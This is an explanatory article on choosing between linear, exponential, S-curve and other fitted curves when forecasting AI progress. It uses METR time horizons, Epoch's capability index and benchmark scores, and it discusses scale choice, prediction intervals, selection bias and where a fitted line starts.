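# Is AI progress linear, exponential or slowing? Choosing between curves when data are sparse

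## What are the rival curves, and what are they fitted to?

Trend extrapolation is one of the main ways of forecasting artificial intelligence. The forecaster takes a measure of what AI systems can do or what they cost, plots the best system available at each date, draws a curve through the points and extends it to predict future values. Developers release a model (the trained system behind a product such as ChatGPT or Claude) that beats every earlier one only a handful of times a year, and most measures go back only a few years. The frontier series, meaning the sequence of models that each set a new best score on release, so usually has ten to thirty entries, and several quite different curves pass close to all of them.

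The best-known rival curves are fitted to data from METR, a research non-profit that rates AI models by the length of the software tasks they can finish. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) plotted twelve frontier models from 2019 to 2025 and found that this length had doubled every 207 days. At that pace, the 110 minutes of OpenAI's o3 in April 2025 would grow to about 72 hours by April 2028. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-curve, which starts out nearly exponential and then levels off, to METR's figures for fifteen frontier models up to November 2025. The curve was steepest on 6 June 2025. An S-curve of this kind is steepest at half its final height, and the best models that summer could finish tasks of roughly an hour and a half to two hours, so the curve must level off at around three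 or four hours. The two forecasts for 2028 differ by a factor of about twenty, though they use largely the same data.

That ceiling has already proved too low, since METR (2026) puts a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about twelve hours. But Ge and colleagues offered their curve to show how fragile such forecasts are, not as a forecast of their own, and it still shows that.

### Four kinds of series

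The simplest series is benchmark accuracy. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule, and the series records the percentage that each new model gets right. Accuracy doesn't distinguish bad models from terrible ones, which all score 0% (or about 25% if the questions offer four choices), or good models from superb ones, which all score close to 100%. Scores on most benchmarks go from one extreme to the other within years or even months, so an accuracy series bends towards a ceiling however fast the models are improving.

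Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by joining many benchmarks into one scale. They gave each model $m$ a capability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$, and assumed

$$\text{score}(m,b)=\sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1, and turns zero into one half. A model therefore scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals the model's capability. A computer searched for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Two models can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks, as long as enough other scores link them.

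The research group Epoch AI publishes a running version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Adding the same constant to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and the scale can be stretched in a similar way, so Epoch AI has to choose the zero and the unit. It does this by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On that scale, a model at 140 should score about 25% on ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, and a model at 150 about 72%. The index has no maximum. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the index became Bayesian in November 2026 and now gives each model a range of plausible values as well as a score. Those ranges can be wide, especially for older models. An earlier edition from Epoch AI put the first GPT-4 at 125.8, with an interval from 114.6 to 132.7.

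METR's measure, the 50% time horizon, has units that anyone can read. The current suite holds 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that take people anywhere from a second to more than twenty hours. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them against the clock and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task. Where it has no usable human time, an expert's estimate stands in; Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, put the share of such tasks at 29%. The AI model then attempts every task several times. Its success rate drops as tasks get longer, and METR fits a logistic curve to the drop:

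$$p=\sigma\big(\beta(\log h-\log t)\big).$$

Here $t$ is the length of the task, $p$ is the chance of success, and $\beta$ sets how sharply $p$ falls as tasks get longer. At $t=h$ the bracket is zero and $p$ is one half, so $h$ is the horizon. With $h$ at 60 minutes and $\beta$ at 1, the model has an 80% chance on a 15-minute task, 50% on an hour-long one and 20% on a four-hour one. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses, the horizon measures difficulty, not how long an AI can work alone, and the AI usually finishes several times faster than the person.

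Each horizon estimate is quite uncertain. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. The errors are largely correlated across models, since every model faces the same tasks and an unusually easy batch raises every model's estimate. Kwa and colleagues therefore trust the slope of their trend more than any single point on it. The task suite has also run short of hard tasks. The series ends with Claude Mythos in May 2026, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the present suite.

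Neither ECI nor the time horizon is calculated using release dates, so neither has a trend over time built into it. Both use a logistic function, but that does not imply that progress follows an S-curve. In METR's formula, the function describes how one model's performance varies with task length, whereas an S-curve of progress would describe how capability changes over time.

The fourth kind of series tracks prices, which fall over time. The analyst fixes a level of performance and tracks what it costs to buy. *The Price of Progress* (2025) takes this approach and cites earlier estimates that differ widely. Cottier and colleagues found that the price per token (the fragment of text by which developers bill) may fall by a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year, depending on the level of performance. Erol and colleagues measured the cost of a correct answer on two mathematics tests and found that it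 fell by factors of 24.5 and 3.23 a year. A tenfold yearly fall halves the price about every 3.6 months, while a 3.23-fold fall halves it about every seven months.

### Least squares and log scales

Fitting a curve means choosing its parameters, the adjustable numbers in its formula. A straight line $y=a+bt$ has two, the starting level $a$ and the yearly gain $b$. An observation's residual is how far it lies above or below the curve, with a minus sign if it lies below. The least-squares method chooses the parameters that minimize the sum of the squared residuals. If a score is 10, 22 and 29 in three successive years, the line $10+10t$ has residuals of 0, 2 and −1, whose squares add up to 5. The least-squares line is $10.83+9.5t$, which reduces the sum to 4.17.

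Squaring the residuals makes large misses count heavily, so the units they are measured in affect the fit. Most analysts of time horizons work on a log scale, where equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. On this scale an exponential curve $y=ae^{bt}$ becomes a straight line, because $\ln y=\ln a+bt$. Kwa and colleagues fitted this line.

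If a curve predicts 2 minutes for a model observed at 4 minutes, and 2 hours for a model observed at 4 hours, the two residuals are equal on a log scale. In minutes, the second is 60 times the first, or 3,600 times after squaring. A least-squares fit in plain minutes therefore depends mostly on the latest few models. Ge and colleagues fitted their S-curve this way, and they acknowledge that its errors are therefore not directly comparable with those of METR's exponential.

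Extra parameters let a curve follow the points more closely, including their noise. Kwa and colleagues had data on twelve AI models and used two parameters because they expected a more complex curve to overfit. Statisticians can also guard against overfitting with scores that penalize each added parameter (AICc and BIC) or by testing the curve on points held back from the fit (cross-validation).

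### The candidates

All the curves below describe a hypothetical quantity that is 10 today and 20 a year from now. Where those two points aren't enough to fix a formula's parameters, the table states the choice that fixes the rest.

| Curve | Formula ($t$ in years) | Shape | Year 2 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | $y=a+bt$ | Same gain every year | 30 | 50 |
| Exponential | $y=ae^{bt}$ | Same percentage gain every year | 40 | 160 |
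| Square-root | $y=a+b\sqrt{t}$ | Shrinking gains, no ceiling | 24.1 | 30 |
| Logarithmic | $y=a+b\ln(1+t)$ | Shrinking gains, no ceiling, slowest in the long run | 25.8 | 33.2 |
| Saturating | $y=L-ce^{-kt}$ | Gap to the ceiling $L$ (here 30) halves each year | 25 | 28.8 |
| S-curve | $y=\dfrac{L}{1+e^{-k(t-t_0)}}$ | Nearly exponential, then levels off at $L$ (here 100) | 36 | 74 |
| Quadratic | $y=a+bt+ct^2$ | Yearly gain itself rises by a fixed amount (here 10) | 40 | 110 |
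| Hyperbolic | $y=a+\dfrac{b}{t_0-t}$ | Goes to infinity at the date $t_0$ (here $a=0$) | infinite | none |
| Line with a breakpoint | $y=a+bt+c\max(0,t-\tau)$ | Slope changes at the date $\tau$ (here it doubles at year 1) | 40 | 80 |

The exponential, the quadratic and the broken line agree at years 0, 1 and 2, but by year 4 they reach 160, 110 and 80 respectively. Even with error-free measurements from those first three points, we couldn't tell which curve was right, and real measurements contain substantial error.

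The reasons for taking a particular curve seriously often come from outside the data being fitted. A hyperbola reaches infinity at a finite date, which most measurable quantities can't do, but the time horizon could. Kwa and colleagues point out that a system able to do every task a human expert can, at the required success rate, would have an infinite horizon by definition, and that growth towards that point would have to be faster than any exponential. Growth is superexponential when its percentage rate rises over time. The double exponential, in which the logarithm of the quantity grows exponentially, is a milder form of superexponential growth than the hyperbola.

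A breakpoint makes sense when something changed at about a known date. Epoch AI puts one in ECI at April 2024, after which the best score rose about 90% faster. That was roughly when "reasoning" models arrived, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. An S-curve suits a technique whose gains shrink as it nears a limit.

A comparison can only select from the curves it includes. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight, from a straight line to a hyperbola, and constrained the smooth ones so that none could rise at a slowing rate. Only the two made of separate line segments could have shown a slowdown. That was reasonable for a study of whether progress had sped up, but it means a straight line's success there is little evidence against a square-root curve or an S-curve, since neither was tested.

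### Slowing with a ceiling and without one

Square-root and logarithmic curves keep slowing but eventually pass every level. In the table, the square-root curve reaches 100 in year 81 and the logarithmic curve in year 511, while the saturating curve never passes 30. Yet over the first four years the square-root curve runs 20, 24.1, 27.3, 30 and the saturating curve 20, 25, 27.5, 28.8. These values differ by at most about 5%, which is far less than the uncertainty on a typical time horizon. By year 16 the square-root curve is at 50 and the saturating curve is still at about 30. A forecaster can therefore have decent evidence that progress is slowing but almost none about whether it has a ceiling.

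S-curves are even harder to pin down before they bend. If the table's ceiling were 1,000 instead of 100 and the first two points stayed the same, the S-curve would reach 39.6 in year 2, against 40 for the exponential. METR says it doesn't use a logistic trend because, when the data cover only the left-hand side of the curve, small changes in them produce wildly different ceilings. But if the early part of an S-curve looks the same as an exponential, a good exponential fit can't rule out an S-curve.

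### "Not exponential" does not mean "slowing"

Suppose the best time horizon grows by two hours every six months, from 2 hours to 4, 6, 8 and 10. This trend is linear in hours, but the percentage gains shrink from 100 to 50, 33 and 25. The first doubling takes six months, the second a year and the third two years, so the same series is a decelerating curve on a log scale. If horizons no longer grow exponentially and the log-scale line bends down, progress in hours may still be steady.

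The quadratic in the table gains 10, 20, 30 and 40 in successive years, so it accelerates in plain units even as its yearly growth factor falls from 2 to 1.57. A claim that progress is slowing therefore has no definite meaning without a stated scale.

The same translation links ECI to the time horizon. Epoch AI noted that when the index launched, a gain of about 5 points went with one doubling of the horizon. Ho and colleagues, working in the original units before the rescaling to 130 and 150, fitted

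$$\text{time horizon}=e^{\,3.69\,C-4.58}$$

and found frontier capability $C$ rising in a straight line by about 0.55 a year. Put into the formula, that line makes the horizon grow 7.6-fold a year, a doubling about every four months. Run it the other way, with a horizon that gains a fixed number of hours each year, and capability rises only logarithmically. Researchers dispute which of the two scales is the better gauge of progress, but the arithmetic does not depend on the answer: if the formula holds, a straight line in capability is an exponential in hours.

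## Does the answer depend on the scale of measurement?

The same conversion between scales appears in data from real models, and percent correct gives a curve with a third shape. Epoch AI published the ECI of many models alongside their scores on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition-style mathematics problems, and METR measured time horizons for five of those models.

| Model | Released | Percent correct | ECI (2025 edition) | 50% time horizon |
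|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1% | 125.7 | 3.5 min |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 6% | 128.4 | about 5 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 58% | 139.2 | 60 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 84% | 144.3 | 121 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 91% | 149.6 | 214 min |

Each of the last two steps, from one model to the next, adds about 5 ECI points. The same steps add 26 and then 7 points in percent correct. The horizon doubles and then nearly doubles again, adding 61 minutes and then 93. When the three newest models are plotted one after another, their scores flatten in percent correct, rise in a straight line in ECI and curve upwards in minutes.

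The example makes progress look a little more regular than it was. The models didn't arrive at even intervals (o3 came seven weeks after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and GPT-5 sixteen weeks after o3), and in a later edition of the index the two steps are 5.3 and 2.9 points. But Epoch AI looked at all the record-setting models from September 2024 to June 2026, not just these three, and found that the best ECI rose linearly by 14 points a year.

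### From percent correct to log-odds to hours

The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a model that gets 75% of questions right has odds of 3 to 1. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. METR's formula from the previous section can be rearranged to give the horizon $h$ of a model that succeeds with probability $p$ on tasks of length $t$:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta(\ln h-\ln t)\quad\Rightarrow\quad h=t\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

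When $\beta$ is 1, the horizon is the task length multiplied by the odds of success. Suppose seven successive models attempt tasks that take a person one hour, and the odds of success triple from each model to the next.

| Model | Percent correct | Gain in points | Odds | Log-odds | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | | 1 to 9 | −2.20 | 6.7 min |
| 2 | 25% | 15 | 1 to 3 | −1.10 | 20 min |
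| 3 | 50% | 25 | 1 to 1 | 0 | 1 hour |
| 4 | 75% | 25 | 3 to 1 | 1.10 | 3 hours |
| 5 | 90% | 15 | 9 to 1 | 2.20 | 9 hours |
| 6 | 96.4% | 6.4 | 27 to 1 | 3.30 | 27 hours |
| 7 | 98.8% | 2.4 | 81 to 1 | 4.39 | 81 hours |

The models make the same progress from each row to the next. Each step raises the log-odds by 1.10 and triples the horizon, but the gain in accuracy grows, peaks and then falls almost to zero. If $\beta$ were 0.5, each step would multiply the horizon by nine instead of three, but the growth would still be exponential.

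Accuracy must flatten sharply as it nears 100%, because under the logistic formula a small gain in log-odds raises accuracy, $p$, by about $p(1-p)$ times that gain. This factor is 0.25 at 50% correct, 0.09 at 90% and 0.01 at 99%, so the same gain in log-odds raises accuracy about 25 times as much at 50% as at 99%.

How soon the flattening comes depends on the test. Epoch AI assigns ARC-AGI and WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark, the same difficulty but different slopes. A model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 more on WeirdML. If the best models gained 14 points a year, that improvement would take eleven months on ARC-AGI and two and a half years on WeirdML. An analyst who followed only ARC-AGI could report rapid progress and then a plateau while ECI rose at a constant rate.

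Log-odds remove the ceiling, but they magnify errors near it. Going from 98 to 99 correct answers out of 100 raises the log-odds by 0.70, about as much as going from 50 to 67. One lucky guess or wrongly marked question near the top can therefore count as much as seventeen questions in the middle. METR (2026) warns that broken tasks could cap every model's score at 98%, which would make the measured 99% time horizon zero. For the real models above, the last two steps on the mathematics test are 1.3 and 0.7 in log-odds, so the conversion removes much, but not all, of the flattening.

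### The argument from raw scores

*Large language models are not improving exponentially*, a March 2026 blog post, responds to Ethan Mollick, a management professor at the Wharton School who had drawn exponential curves through scores on four benchmarks and concluded that AI was improving exponentially. The post objects that all four scores are percentages, which cannot exceed 100%. On GDPval, which compares AI work with that of human experts, Mollick's curve doubled every 237 days and would have passed 100% around 21 April 2026. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the eight newest models all scored below his curve. The post concludes that the data fit an S-curve better and are evidence against continuing exponential improvement.

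An exponential in percent correct is a bad forecast, and a run of eight residuals with the same sign is a good reason to reject one. But the conclusion about AI doesn't follow. In the hypothetical table above, accuracy follows a perfect S-curve while the horizon triples with every model. We would see an S-curve in percent correct if underlying ability were growing steadily, and also if it were slowing or speeding up moderately, so finding one is little evidence of which is happening.

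The post anticipates part of this reply, arguing that if a metric is meaningful, so is its 100% ceiling. But the ceiling is only the limit of what the test can measure. A student who gets full marks in a school algebra exam can't score any higher, but may still be learning mathematics as fast as ever.

The same reasoning counts against Mollick's argument. The bottom of an S-curve looks exponential, so the scale produces the rapid growth of low scores as much as it produces the later flattening. GPT-4o scored six times as high as GPT-4 on the mathematics test, but less than three points higher on the ECI. Raw scores are most informative in the middle of the range, where Ho and colleagues assume that accuracy rises roughly in line with capability.

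The post's objection that some of the rise in scores may reflect larger spending on each answer applies on any scale. On Pencil Puzzle Bench, a collection of logic puzzles, the leading model cost $8.08 per attempt, while a much weaker one cost $0.28.

### Does METR's exponential come from the way its tasks are spaced?

*How to game the METR plot*, posted on the forum LessWrong by the user shash42 in December 2025, makes a more precise criticism of the time horizon. The best horizons in 2025 were between one and four hours, but METR's suite had only 14 tasks of that length. Their topics were public, so a developer could train on similar problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of the one-to-two-hour tasks but on none of the six or so that took two to four hours, and those failures helped lower its estimated horizon to 59 minutes.

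As a deeper objection, the post suggests that the trend's exponential shape follows "almost tautologically" from METR's logistic formula. The author recovered the exponential using only each model's overall accuracy, the list of task lengths and a fixed slope of 0.7, without any information about which tasks each model had solved.

In the comments, a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, replied that the logistic formula wasn't responsible for the exponential, since a crude straight-line fit of success against log task length also produced one, though with huge error bars on some models. The employee suggested that the trend is exponential because the tasks are spread roughly evenly in log length and the models' raw scores on them have risen at a roughly steady rate. Another commenter estimated each horizon from nearby tasks alone, with no assumed curve, and found a similar trend.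 METR's later tests also suggest that the choice of formula has little effect on the trend. Across about a dozen ways of relating success to task length, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, the model most sensitive to the choice, varied by a factor of about 1.5, which is little more than half a doubling on a trend that spans many doublings.

Does spacing the tasks evenly on a log scale create the exponential? In a hypothetical suite, ten tasks take 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512 minutes, and each model solves every task up to its horizon and none beyond it. Each extra task solved adds ten points to the score and doubles the horizon, so steady gains in score become exponential gains in minutes. A second suite has ten tasks that take 50, 100, 150 and so on up to 500 minutes. Models with horizons of 64, 128, 256 and 512 minutes score 70%, 80%, 90% and 100% on the first suite, but 10%, 20%, 50% and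 100% on the second.

The spacing of the tasks therefore determines the shape of the score but barely changes the horizons. Log spacing explains why METR's raw scores rise in a straight line while horizons grow exponentially, but it couldn't have produced exponential growth in horizons measured in minutes if the models had stopped solving longer tasks. One of METR's authors made a related point in the thread, that the tasks need to span many orders of magnitude but don't need exact log spacing. The more important choice is to measure difficulty in human time, which has to be justified separately.

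The complaint about thin data is stronger. The same author agreed that the number and distribution of tasks was near the top of the list of limitations. METR has since enlarged the suite, but people have been timed on only five of its 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. METR also checked whether public tasks inflate the results. Leaving them out changed most models' horizons by 5 to 10%, but cut Claude Opus 4.6's from about 12 hours to about 7. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks. The check can't settle the worry about gaming, because a developer who trains on cybersecurity contests will do better on private cybersecurity tasks too. Such training would make the trend a poor guide to other kinds of work, even if the trend were measured perfectly.

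### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

If human time is the measure, equal ratios of human time should mean roughly equal steps in difficulty for AI. METR's formula assumes that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian tested this in October 2026, using METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced the line with a spline, a flexible curve, which they allowed to rise at varying rates but never fall, and fitted one spline to all the models together.

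The fitted curve is close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task in METR's suite is hardly more difficult for an AI than a two-minute one. By this fit, going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains and look identical on METR's chart.

To check that the bend wasn't just noise, they divided the 79 families of related tasks into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. Their spline models scored better than a straight-line model on all twelve measures of predictive accuracy. Most of the improvement came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, where the flat stretch matters most. For most individual AI models, the difference was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, so the evidence comes from the pooled results.

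The flat stretch could in principle have made progress look faster as models crossed it. This is an inference from Nguyen and Fithian's results. They don't address the question, and they say explicitly that they don't challenge the exponential growth. If difficulty barely changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, a small gain in ability could raise a model's horizon fifteenfold. The timing also fits. METR's horizons rose from about 5 minutes for GPT-4o to 60 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in nine and a half months, doubling about every 80 days, compared with an average of 131 days since 2023.

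But METR's published horizons probably avoid most of this effect, because they were calculated with the straight line. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability in log-odds, without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, those abilities match the logarithms of METR's published horizons almost exactly ($R^2=0.996$, where 1 is a perfect match). METR's chart is therefore effectively a chart of ability with its axis labelled in minutes. The flat stretch makes those labels unreliable between 2 and 30 minutes, but it shouldn't have bent the published curve much. It would distort horizons recalculated with the spline. Those horizons are more faithful to the definition of a time horizon but are a worse guide to the pace of progress. The flat stretch also can't explain the 2024 speed-up that Epoch AI found in ECI, because ECI contains no human times.

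The same problem could recur for tasks longer than about 30 hours, where METR has no data. Nguyen and Fithian point out that difficulty might rise more slowly or more quickly with length beyond that point. Anyone who forecasts month-long horizons is assuming that the next tenfold increase in task length will be about as hard for AI as the last one.

### Does general capability have a unit?

Any measure that keeps rising can be rescaled so that its graph is a straight line. If we replace each score with the date on which a model first reached it, the best score rises by exactly one year per year. The new scale ranks every model in the same order, and other scales that preserve this order would produce an exponential or a plateau. So to say that capability itself is growing linearly or exponentially, we need a reason to believe that equal steps on the chosen scale represent equal increases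 in capability.

Unlike temperature, intellectual performance mostly has no natural scale. One commenter on *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that having twice someone's chess rating doesn't make you twice as good at chess. The commenter noted that o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 66%, 70% and 75% of METR's tasks, a gain of nine percentage points over most of a year of enormous investment, while capability measured in hours tripled. They doubted that a programmer who solved 75% of the tasks would be three times as good as one who solved 65%.

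Taken literally, hours lead to odd conclusions. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6, released ten weeks later, at 719. If an hour of horizon were a fixed amount of capability, this one upgrade would have been a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Claude Opus 4.5. (METR corrected its method between the two estimates, but the correction lowered recent models' horizons, so the older figure is if anything too high.)

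A METR author defended the exponential by arguing that a task one level more complex usually consists of several simpler ones, as getting groceries consists of driving to the shop, shopping and driving back. The time a human needs therefore multiplies with each level. This is a good explanation of why horizons should grow exponentially, but it also partly supports the critics. If models climb levels of complexity at a steady rate, progress is linear in levels and exponential in hours, and the argument gives no reason to measure capability in one rather than the other.

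ECI doesn't settle the matter either. Epoch AI says the index is linear "in theory", so a gain from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. That equality depends on the logistic function used to turn scores into capability, and a different S-shaped function would stretch parts of the scale and squeeze others. ECI roughly agrees with the logarithm of the time horizon, rising by an average of about four points per doubling of the horizon for the five models in the first table. This is somewhat reassuring, but both measures are built on a logistic function, so some of the agreement may come from the method.

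### What survives a change of scale

Stretching or compressing the scale doesn't change the order of the models, as long as the new scale preserves the ranking. If GPT-5 is ahead of o3 in ECI, it stays ahead. The date when one model passes another's score doesn't change either. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, passed GPT-5's ECI of 150 in April 2026, eight months after GPT-5 came out, and the gap is still eight months on the new scale. A forecast that some model will pass a named test by a named date is also unaffected.

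A sudden change of pace also survives a smooth relabelling of the scale. If progress abruptly doubles its speed on one scale, relabelling multiplies the slopes just before and just after the breakpoint by the same factor, so their ratio is still two. A gradual bend may not survive, because relabelling can straighten or reverse it. Real series have few models near any breakpoint, so it is hard to tell a sudden change from a gradual bend.

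For most decisions, the practical approach is to fit the trend on a scale where it is simple, then convert the forecast into the unit that matters. For example, a company might want an AI to handle one-hour tasks. With $\beta$ at 1, a 90% success rate requires a 9-hour horizon, and a 98% success rate requires a 49-hour one. If horizons double every 131 days, a company that needs 90% must wait about 14 months after the horizon reaches one hour, and one that needs 98% must wait about two years. The second date is much less certain, because METR's suite is too small to measure such high reliability and models sometimes fail even very easy tasks.

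The kind of work matters as much as the success rate. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer-use tasks than on software. That gap is five to seven doublings, or about two years or a little more at the same pace. Horizon length also doesn't convert directly into productivity. Doubling the horizon may halve the number of times a person steps in, but each intervention then involves more code and more complicated failures. One METR author guessed that doubling the horizon might speed up long tasks by a factor of only about 1.2. METR says a better estimate would require recording how long people spend prompting, waiting for and checking the AI as they work.

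## Why can a straight line through a few points mislead?

Even on a scale where the trend looks straight, a forecast from a fitted line can be wrong in several ways, and the standard error range covers only some of them. That range is the prediction interval, in which a new observation should fall with a stated probability if the line is right. For a line fitted to $n$ models with release dates $t_i$, the 95% interval at a date $t^*$ is

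$$\hat y(t^*)\pm q\,s\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{n}+\frac{(t^*-\bar t)^2}{\sum_i (t_i-\bar t)^2}}.$$

$\hat y(t^*)$ is the height of the line at date $t^*$, $\bar t$ is the average release date, and $s$ is the typical size of a residual (the square root of the summed squared residuals divided by $n-2$). The multiplier $q$ is larger when $s$ is estimated from fewer points, falling from 2.26 for eleven models to 1.96 for a very large number. Under the root, the 1 represents the scatter of the new observation and $1/n$ represents uncertainty about the height of the line. The last term represents uncertainty about the slope and grows with the square of the distance between $t^*$ and $\bar t$.

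METR's Time Horizon 1.1 has eleven record-setting models. A simplified version has eleven models released one per quarter over two and a half years. Their horizons double every 131 days and typically fall above or below the log-scale trend line by half a doubling (a factor of 1.4).

| Date of forecast | Interval, in doublings | As a factor |
|---|---|---|
| Middle of the data | ±1.2 | 2.3 either way |
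| 1 year after the last model | ±1.5 | 2.9 either way |
| 3 years after | ±2.2 | 4.5 either way |
| 5 years after | ±2.9 | 7.7 either way |

These intervals are surprisingly narrow for a quantity that grows about 330-fold in three years, because the formula assumes the trend is a straight line. If the true curve has a different shape, a narrow interval can be completely wrong.

As an extreme example, suppose we observe an S-curve with a ceiling of 100, without any error, at eleven dates as it climbs from 10 to 90. A straight line fits these points closely. But fifteen months after the last one, the line's 95% prediction interval runs from 128 to 146, while the curve is at 99 and can never pass 100.

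### A high R² is weak evidence of a straight line

Analysts often defend a trend line by quoting its $R^2$, the share of the variation in the points that the line accounts for. In the S-curve example, $R^2$ is 0.99.

A straight line can fit a few points well even when they come from a curve. With eleven evenly spaced, error-free points, a straight line gets an $R^2$ of 0.93 on an exponential that grows eightfold and 0.92 on a square-root curve that starts from zero. Most of the variation in any rising series is the rise itself, which a straight line captures whether or not the series bends.

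The residuals are more informative. In the S-curve example, the first point lies above the line, the next four below it, the middle one on it, the next four above it and the last one below. Random errors would rarely produce such a pattern. But the largest of these residuals is under four points on a scale of 100, so measurement errors of five or ten points would hide the pattern.

Time horizons have much larger errors than that, and the same difficulty appears in the real data. The post *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four plausible curves to the Time Horizon 1.1 results. All four fitted about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

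### Which models get onto the chart

A frontier series includes only the top-scoring models, and a model can score highest partly through luck. If two equally capable models each have a random error of half a doubling, the one that scores higher will typically look about 20% better than it is. With ten equally capable models, the top scorer will typically look about 70% better than it is.

A constant bias of this kind would raise the whole line without changing its slope. But the bias grows with the number of serious competitors, and that number has risen. If it rose from two to ten over the eleven-model series, selection alone would make the trend look about 7% faster. The effect on METR's chart is probably smaller, because all the models share much of the error, and a shared error doesn't help one model beat another.

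Some records may also be missing. METR warns readers not to treat its chart as a complete list of the most capable models. In mid-2026, METR had no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3. If a record-setting model goes untested, the frontier looks flat until the next tested model comes out.

A line through the record-setting models also overstates what is available on most days, because the line keeps rising between records while the best available model stays the same. With one record per quarter, the best model on a randomly chosen day is about 45 days old, so its horizon is about a fifth below the line. Forecasters should allow for this when predicting what will be available on a particular date, such as the end of a year.

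### Eleven models are fewer than eleven independent observations

Developers build each new model partly from the data, methods and code behind the previous one, so if one model does unusually well on METR's tasks for its date, its successor probably will too. Successive points then tend to fall on the same side of the fitted line, and each new point adds less information than an independent one would.

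Suppose neighbouring residuals in the eleven-model series have a correlation of 0.5, which falls to 0.25 for models two places apart and keeps halving. The slope is then about 1.7 times as uncertain as the standard formula indicates. Part of the extra uncertainty comes from runs of residuals on the same side of the line, which can tilt it. The rest arises because the fitted line shifts towards each run, which makes the residuals smaller than the true errors.

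Adding other benchmarks helps less than it seems to, for a similar reason. METR has found exponential trends in several other kinds of work, but a critic of its chart, writing on the site Transformer, argues that those measurements share the chart's weaknesses: many of the human completion times are guesses, the tasks are similarly unrealistic, and developers train hard for all of them. Benchmarks with the same faults don't independently confirm the trend, though they would still help guard against faults peculiar to one task suite, such as a few badly timed tasks.

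### Where the line starts, and what holds its ends

The forecaster also has to choose where the line begins. In the data for Time Horizon 1.1, METR found a doubling time of 196 days from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. Starting each trend from Claude Opus 4.5, at 320 minutes in November 2025, gives the following forecasts:

| Trend begins | Doubling time | Horizon at end of 2026 | Horizon at end of 2028 |
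|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 22 hours | 290 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 45 hours | 2,100 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 122 hours | 36,000 hours |

The three forecasts for 2028 are about seven weeks, one year and eighteen years of human work, at 2,000 working hours a year. All three lines are exponentials fitted to METR's measurements, and none of their prediction intervals includes the uncertainty about where to start the fit.

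The choice affected a real forecast, which Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, describes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). In January 2026 Cotra noted that the trend from 2019 implied a horizon of just under 20 hours by the end of the year, and chose a median of 24 hours to allow for a possible recent speed-up. In March, after Claude Opus 4.6 was measured at about 12 hours, Cotra raised the guess to over 100 hours. The two guesses are close to the top and bottom rows of the table.

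Starting the trend line later excludes models that may belong to an earlier era, but it leaves fewer points. The LessWrong user ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025. Both are longer than the 109 days that METR's older suite gives for the whole period from the start of 2024 to November 2025. Each window contains only a handful of models, so including or excluding one release can change the estimate considerably. Short windows can also hide a real change. Epoch AI found no speed-up on the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little for a reliable test.

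The points at either end matter most because a fitted line pivots around the middle of the data. If a model's measured value moves by $\delta$, the slope changes by

$$\Delta b=\delta\,\frac{t_i-\bar t}{\sum_j (t_j-\bar t)^2}.$$

For the middle model of the eleven, the top of the fraction is zero, so doubling its horizon doesn't change the slope and raises a three-year forecast by about 6%. The last model has more influence on the line, which statisticians call leverage. Doubling its horizon cuts the doubling time from 131 days to 123 and raises the same forecast by about 80%.

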